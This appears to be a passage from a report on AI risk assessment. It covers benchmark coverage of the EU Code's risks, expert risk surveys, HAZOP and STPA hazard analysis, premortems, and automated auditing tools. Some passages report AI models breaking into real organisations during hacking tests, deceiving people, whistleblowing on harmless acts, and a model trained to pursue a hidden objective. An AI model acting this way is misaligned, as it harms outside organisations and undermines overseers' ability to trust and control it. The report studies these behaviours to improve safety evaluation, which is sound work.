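AGORA also includes only documents that deal directly with AI. General environmental law may govern a data centre's water use, and competition law may govern a merger between two AI companies, but the map leaves both out. Environmental harm and power centralisation may therefore be less neglected than they look.

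### Counting benchmark questions

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can have gaps too. In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues examined every question in six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Exam knowledge in 57 subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning |
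| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Varied tasks that powerful models have found difficult |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Very hard questions written by experts |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Whether a model repeats common falsehoods |

That makes 194,955 questions. The taxonomy came from the EU's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled the whole collection and could give a question more than one label.

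More than 100,000 questions tested for hallucination and about 56,000 for bias, but only 31 concerned offensive hacking and 17 CBRN weapons. Gemini found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The check against human experts provides little evidence that these small counts are accurate. If only 17 questions in the collection concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average. The sample therefore probably contained none, and nobody knows how reliably Gemini recognises such questions. The true count could be several times higher, although it would still be far smaller than the count for hallucination.

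The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues reviewed five developers' public documentation and listed 23 benchmarks that the developers used. They analysed five of the 23 and added Humanity's Last Exam. They left out coding tests because these seemed to have little direct relevance to safety, although hacking and AI research both depend heavily on writing software. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, even though it was used by as many developers as CommonsenseQA was.

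The collection also left out the tests that developers and outside evaluators such as METR design specifically to find dangerous abilities. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these tests but argue that they are often confidential and so play no part in public accountability. The complaint is fair, since outsiders can't check a test they have never seen. But some of the secrecy is justified, because published questions about building weapons could help an attacker and might end up in the training data of the models they were supposed to test. The zeros show a gap in six public benchmarks, but developers and outside evaluators may still have been testing for these abilities.

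### How manipulation reached 88%

Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks covered the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess. The Code does not say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the researchers decided this themselves. For harmful manipulation, they added the questions labelled as testing hallucination, bias, manipulation itself, the handling of several media such as text and images, and misalignment:

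104,640 + 56,249 + 642 + 9,502 + 813 = 171,846

These questions make up 88.2% of the collection, but only 642 of them were about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, because a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question counted as a hallucination, even though getting the date of a battle wrong doesn't manipulate anyone. Adding the labels together also counts some questions more than once.

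The next table compares the published figures with a narrower count that includes only the abilities most central to each risk. For loss of control, those abilities are evading oversight, self-replication and automated AI research.

| Risk | Published coverage | Questions on the central abilities | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 | 0.33% |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | 17 | 0.009% |
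| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 | 0.016% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |

Manipulation still has the largest share on the narrower count, but each of the four risks accounts for fewer than one question in 300. This supports Prandi and colleagues' main conclusion that public benchmarks alone cannot show that a model meets the Code's requirements, but it undermines their claim that manipulation is an exception. A developer who relied on the 88% figure might decide that no further tests of manipulation were needed.

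The number of questions is also a weak proxy for how thoroughly anyone has tested a risk. One exercise in which a model tries to escape from an isolated computer may reveal more about loss of control than 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but it would count for about 0.0005% of this collection.

### Starting from the risks

By September 2026, researchers could assemble public tests for all four of the Code's risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the four risks and looked for tests that would provide evidence about each, the reverse of Prandi and colleagues' approach. Their Systemic Risk Index scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, less than 1% of the number of items in the earlier collection.

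A model may have seen a public test during training, so Emmerson and colleagues also reword each item and place it in a simulated workplace. Users can see a model's average score across these versions or a score based on its worst answer to each item. The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72 out of 100, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50 and Llama's is 36.

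Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the new index still covers the risks unevenly. Two language models graded the same 12,039 answers, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. Some tests have fixed correct answers and didn't need this grading, so the index as a whole may be more balanced.

Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human rater compared eight paraphrased items about manipulation with the originals and judged that only four still tested the same harm. A reworded item can therefore be counted as covering a risk that it no longer tests.

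Public tests are only useful if people understand their limits. In a small survey of people who had tried the index, 20 of 21 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Do the gaps match the dangers?

A gap in coverage matters more if the risk is serious. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the same 24 subdomains that the governance map uses, so we can roughly compare their severity ratings with the map's coverage. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe on average, assuming organisations and governments carry on as usual.

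| Risk | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | Coverage in the governance map |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | In neither group of five |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or countries racing each other) | 16.6% | In neither group of five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | In neither group of five |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Among the five least covered |
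| False information | 12.8% | In neither group of five |

None of these five risks is among the five that governance documents cover most. Environmental harm is among the least covered, but the experts gave it and four other risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if organisations took practical steps to reduce the danger.

The exact order of the experts' ranking is not reliable. The average severity ratings of the top five risks differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation ran from 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the group of raters varied by risk, and only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm. Specialists may also be unusually worried about their own subject.

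The survey's design affected the results too. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when every expert could choose three main concerns from the whole list. The severity scale also had a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose. The researchers ran the survey three times and pre-filled the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but may have discouraged experts from changing their minds, as pre-filled forms did with the auditors.

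Power centralisation is the most convincing mismatch because it ranked high on both questions. It was fourth for severity, and 23.5% of the experts chose it as a main concern, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

Commercial interests are one possible explanation. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an online post comparing 21 laws, company frameworks and declarations with 29 kinds of risk, argues that companies' frameworks ignore risks the companies contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses. This is plausible for company policies, since few firms would volunteer to limit their own market share. It explains the MIT map less well, because the map consists mostly of government documents, although lobbying can shape those too, as it did in New York.

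### What incident databases add

Privacy and security are among the subjects that governance documents cover most, but they accounted for far fewer incidents than malicious use did in Rao and colleagues' count from the AI Incident Database, a record of past harm. Governments may still have the right priorities. Privacy rules may be preventing incidents, or journalists may report a data leak without mentioning that AI was involved.

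An incident database is better at recording events that happen on a particular day to people who notice them, such as a deepfake scam, than gradual changes such as a concentration of power. The categories in Rao and colleagues' comparison account for about 94% of the incidents. All other harms make up the remaining 6% or so, perhaps because they are rare or because they seldom make a good news story.

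Past incidents also provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose the experts are right that weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and that the risk is the same each year. The chance of getting through the first year without one is then 0.79^(1/5), or about 95%, so a year without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

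Some incidents are missing from incident databases because nobody knows about them. Anthropic took seven months to notice the January 2026 break-in by a Claude model, so a database built from news reports could not have included it during that time.

### Blanks, mentions and missing categories

A document can cover a risk well and still give little protection against it. California's SB 53 names loss of control, so it would score well on that risk in most coverage studies. Yet OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold.

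Stricter scoring can solve part of this problem. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores each document from 0 to 3 on what it requires, and gives aspirational statements no more than 1. This would separate a binding law from a declaration of good intentions. It might not reveal the weakness in SB 53, whose requirement is binding but has a high threshold. To find that, someone would have to check whether the law applied to a realistic incident.

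An organisation may address a risk in a document that a comparison leaves out, so a blank doesn't always mean that it has ignored the risk. A study of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy alone might report a gap on hacking, which the company covers in its system cards instead. Researchers could reduce such errors by asking an organisation where else it addresses a risk before reporting a gap.

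Scores based on subject also hide differences in timing. Slattery and colleagues separately classified the risks in their lists by when they occur: 62% occur after deployment, 13% occur before it, and the remaining 25% span both periods or have no clear timing. A company that looks for dangerous capabilities only after release would get the same credit on the 24 subdomains as one that starts during training. This omission is serious because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

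Gaps in the taxonomy itself are the hardest to find, because researchers can't score documents on a category they don't have. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six broad areas such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Many of the risks they had collected did not fit, most commonly those involving failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. They kept revising the categories until all the relevant risks fit.

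If the taxonomy had kept only its original six areas, a list of AI risks could have omitted misalignment without lowering its score. The final version added a domain for AI safety and system failures, which more than 75% of the lists addressed, so the original taxonomy had lacked one of the most common subjects in the field.

Under this method, a risk that none of the 74 lists mentions never enters the taxonomy, and no list is marked down for omitting it. Slattery and colleagues take suggestions from the public and update the repository about twice a year, but they add only documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. If a paper describes a single new risk, that risk stays out of the taxonomy until someone includes it in a general classification.

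Even a risk in the taxonomy can drop out later in the research. The expert survey included AI welfare, but its severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems. The researchers instructed experts to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Several experts found this difficult and said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their main severity results. Governance documents address AI welfare less than almost any other subject, and the survey can't show whether they should address it more.

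## Methods for finding risks that are not on the list

Coverage studies miss any risk not in their taxonomy. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored described a process for finding new risks, though engineers in other industries have had such processes since the 1960s. Two of the best known use a simple rule to generate many oversight questions, so nobody has to think of each danger first.

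### Guide words for every flow

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s. A team lists what should flow through each part of a system, then combines every flow with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), guide words are meant to stimulate imaginative ideas and start a discussion.

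Suppose an online shop wants an AI assistant to approve refunds. The assistant reads the customer's message and order record, checks the shop's policy, and tells the payment software how much to pay. A HAZOP team might produce this table for the flow of money to the customer.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | A customer who is owed a refund gets nothing | The order record fails to load, and the assistant concludes that there was no order |
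| More | The refund is larger than the price | The assistant reads a price of 3,000 yen as £3,000 |
| Reverse | The shop charges the customer | The assistant sends the payment software a negative number |
| As well as | The customer gets two refunds | The payment software responds slowly, so the assistant tries again |
| Late | The refund arrives after the customer's bank has already returned the money | The assistant keeps waiting for a photo that the customer has sent |
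| Other than | The money goes to the wrong person | A fraudster's message gives the assistant a new account number |

The word "reverse" prompts people to consider a refund that takes money from the customer, which few would think of otherwise. But applying six guide words to the amount, recipient and timing of six flows produces 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 questions, which is a lot for a fairly simple assistant. The usual guide words may also suit pipes better than software that learns. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes them as unproven for machine learning and warns that they might miss some deviations.

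HAZOP's main weakness is that it defines a deviation as a departure from the intended design, so it can miss risks in the design itself. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that the method assumes the intended design is safe. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund any item under £20 without asking for it back. A reseller orders 300 phone cases at £19 each and claims they all arrived broken. The assistant refunds £5,700, as the policy requires, so the team has no deviation to record.

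### Questions from control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not make this assumption. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases, devised it on the theory that accidents happen when people or machines lose control of a process, even if no part has broken.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, each with a controller, the actions it can take, and the feedback it receives. For every action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

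- doesn't take it;
- takes it;
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops too soon or continues for too long.

Finally, they work out why the controller might do this, for example because its feedback is late or wrong.

The refund system has at least two control loops. The assistant controls payments, and a manager controls the assistant by setting its policy and suspending it if necessary. When analysts ask what happens if the assistant does approve a refund, they have to consider situations in which a permitted refund causes a loss, which leads them to the reseller's phone cases.

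We find a different hazard if we ask what happens when the manager suspends the assistant too late. Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday, fraudsters discover a wording that always gets them a refund, and start collecting 40 refunds an hour, each worth £50. The manager next sees a report at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. By then the shop has lost 63 × 40 × £50 = £126,000. Complaints would not alert the manager sooner, since people rarely complain about receiving money they aren't owed.

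A HAZOP team could find the weekend fraud too, by applying "late" to the flow of information to the manager, but only if it had drawn that flow. An STPA team has to draw it because every control loop needs feedback. However, HAZOP's word "reverse" suggests a negative refund more readily than any of STPA's four questions does.

STPA can also miss risks because of its first step, in which analysts list the losses to prevent. If they list only lost money, nothing later in the procedure will make them ask about customers who are wrongly denied a refund.

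### Which method finds more?

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes what she considers the most scientific comparison of the two methods. Before part of a fertiliser plant opened, a qualified team carried out a HAZOP on it and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. The team had not identified the need for this in the HAZOP.

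An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and the necessary fixes with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

This is impressive, but HAZOP had already failed at this plant, since there would have been no fire to investigate if it had found everything important. A fair comparison would also need plants where engineers had used STPA and an accident still happened. Leveson's account mentions hazards that both methods found and hazards that only STPA found, but none that only HAZOP found. She also has an obvious stake in the result.

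Heikkilä and colleagues got a more even result. Three researchers applied STPA to a design for driverless vehicles that move shipping containers around a port, and two others applied HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar hazards, partly because HAZOP's guide words resemble STPA's four questions. STPA was better at handling designs that are dangerous even when they work as intended, but it required more training. Heikkilä and colleagues also note that STPA's handbook doesn't cite the evaluations behind its claim that STPA has always found everything traditional methods found, and more. Their teams were tiny and had agreed on a description of the system beforehand, so this study can't settle whether STPA finds more either.

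### Applying the methods to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to three AI systems, including one under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. They identified a hazard in which a doctor trusts or misreads an imperfect alert and makes the wrong diagnosis. An audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could miss this, because the model might perform acceptably and the harm would come from how the doctor used it. Drawing the control loops also led them to ask who was in charge. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the alerts, the software in effect controls the doctors, even though its developers describe it as an aid.

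*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write code inside a typical leading developer. It uses STPA and two related methods instead of HAZOP, because HAZOP assumes clearly defined parts and isn't designed for a system that might work against its operators.

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
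| Early concept analysis (STECA) | Do the company's published plans assign every safety task to somebody? | Nobody has named responsibility for reporting incidents or for pausing a model |
| STPA | How could a control fail to keep the system safe? | Staff shut an agent down after it has already done harm |
| Functional resonance analysis (FRAM) | Could the system become unsafe through ordinary work? | The company upgrades the agent, but its monitors remain tuned to the old model |

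Another possible risk identified with FRAM is that reviewers are too easily persuaded because they read an agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. This could happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so nobody would record it as a fault.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these problems occur. A company may well have somebody in charge of incident reports without saying so publicly. The researchers also acknowledge that other analysts could draw different loops from the same documents and find different hazards.

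The choice of boundary probably mattered most. Drawing it around the developer was a reasonable way to keep the analysis manageable, but in the misconfigured hacking tests that Anthropic discovered a month later, the test environment and the victims were both outside that boundary.

Analysts increasingly use language models to draft these studies, so the drafting tools become systems to examine too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards including an unlogged call to the language model and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

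### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, takes an hour instead of weeks. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down reasons for the failure. The team then shares the reasons and revises its plan.

In a premortem at the online shop, the manager might say, "It's next March, and we've had to switch the assistant off. What happened?" An employee might write that a newspaper had found that the assistant refused refunds more often to people who wrote in poor English. The earlier analyses could easily have missed this, because each refusal might look reasonable on its own. But a premortem has no rule for working through the system step by step, so it depends on what the participants can imagine.

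*Back to the Future*, a 1989 study of this kind of "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, measured how many reasons people gave for events and what kind they were. It did not measure whether the reasons were correct, because the events were hypothetical and had no true causes. Klein nevertheless cited it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) for the claim, which advocates often repeat, that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

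They also varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible, two things the popular account does not separate. When the event was certain, people gave longer explanations with more concrete reasons, whether it was in the past or the future. A manager could therefore probably skip asking people to imagine that it is next March, as long as everyone treats the failure as a fact.

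Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later tested premortems on students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), they found that a premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. This is an improvement only for plans that deserved less confidence, and the experiment doesn't show that premortems help people tell such plans from good ones.

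### Using one model to investigate another

Open-ended red teaming follows no fixed list of questions. People can do it, but since 2025 developers have increasingly used other AI models for it.

Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short starting instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". An "auditor" model then acts out the situation, playing the users and faking the results of any software the model being tested tries to use. A "judge" model reads the conversation and scores it for various kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

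The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri found deception and whistleblowing in its first trials, on 14 models. In some cases, models tried to report invented companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea. A fixed test of whether models report serious crimes would not have revealed this, because every case in it would have involved a crime.

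The best evidence on whether open-ended searches work comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the goal, and the one that did not was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data.

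Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which succeeded in 13% of single attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. So automated searches can find something that nobody has described to them, but they often miss it, and a clean result from one run is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Faults that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

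Petri's starting instructions are oversight questions, so they limit the search much as a form does. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, yet several of those models later broke into real organisations during hacking tests. An auditor could have invented the kind of hacking exercise that Anthropic's other tests lacked, but nobody had instructed it to explore that area. The judge adds a second limit, since it may give an odd conversation a clean score if none of its categories fits.

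Newer versions address some of these problems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios and measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested. In May, Anthropic handed the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. An independent owner may also choose scenarios that would not have occurred to Anthropic.

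A related Anthropic tool, Bloom, takes a single behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often it occurs. It is a good second step, because somebody first has to know which behaviour to measure.

### Reports without fixed categories

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake and told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

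The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Anyone involved in aviation can report a situation in which they "believe aviation safety was compromised", in the FAA's words, even if it did no harm. They describe what happened in their own words, and experienced pilots and other specialists read and categorize the reports afterward.

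Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total at more than two million reports. But people can report only what they notice. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's January break-in, so a reporting channel would not have helped until somebody read the transcripts.

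The equivalents for AI in 2026 are narrower. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. But the channel covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must believe that the company has broken the law or created a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees a model do something puzzling may be unable to claim either. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, but it is for suspected breaches of the AI Act, and puzzling behaviour is often legal.

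The public can use California's incident portal or submit cases to the AI Incident Database. Neither offers the kind of protection from punishment that persuades pilots to report their own mistakes.

The events of July 2026 suggest that sharing reports between developers would be valuable. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed its breach. If the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May was related, and OpenAI had told other developers about it, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier. Developers have good reasons to hesitate, since a report could expose security weaknesses or help somebody sue. Aviation dealt with the legal risk by removing names and limiting penalties, but an AI incident may be hard to make anonymous when only a handful of companies could have caused it.

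### What open searches cost

Open searches raise many false alarms. Suppose an automated audit produces 10,000 conversations, ten of which contain a serious failure. If the judge model flags nine of the ten, and also 2% of the harmless ones, staff will have about 209 conversations to read, and about 200 of them will be harmless. At 15 minutes each, reading them will take about 52 hours, which a large developer can easily manage before a release. A small company with one safety engineer might reasonably prefer a shorter list.

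The results are also hard to compare. Two HAZOP teams may produce different lists because one had a more imaginative leader, and a model may do worse on a new version of Petri only because the scenarios are harder. A rise in pilots' reports about a runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard of the reporting system. Developers can partly solve this by turning each important discovery into a fixed test, as OpenAI promised to do with sycophancy, while continuing the open search separately.

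Many findings also come with no indication of which matter most. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they lacked the data. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, STPA and HAZOP don't rank findings either, though some companies add a ranking. A manager who receives 436 recommended actions may be tempted to start with the cheapest.

Organizations sometimes fail to act on the risks they find. Before the Texas City oil refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people, the company's own audits had identified serious risks there, but Leveson writes that the audits did not lead to action. The safety consultancy Primatech ends its HAZOP procedure by resolving the recommendations and then following them up. Premortems and automated audits have no such steps built in. A company could add them by requiring a named manager to accept or reject each finding in writing by a set date, although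 that manager would often be under the same pressure to launch as everyone else.
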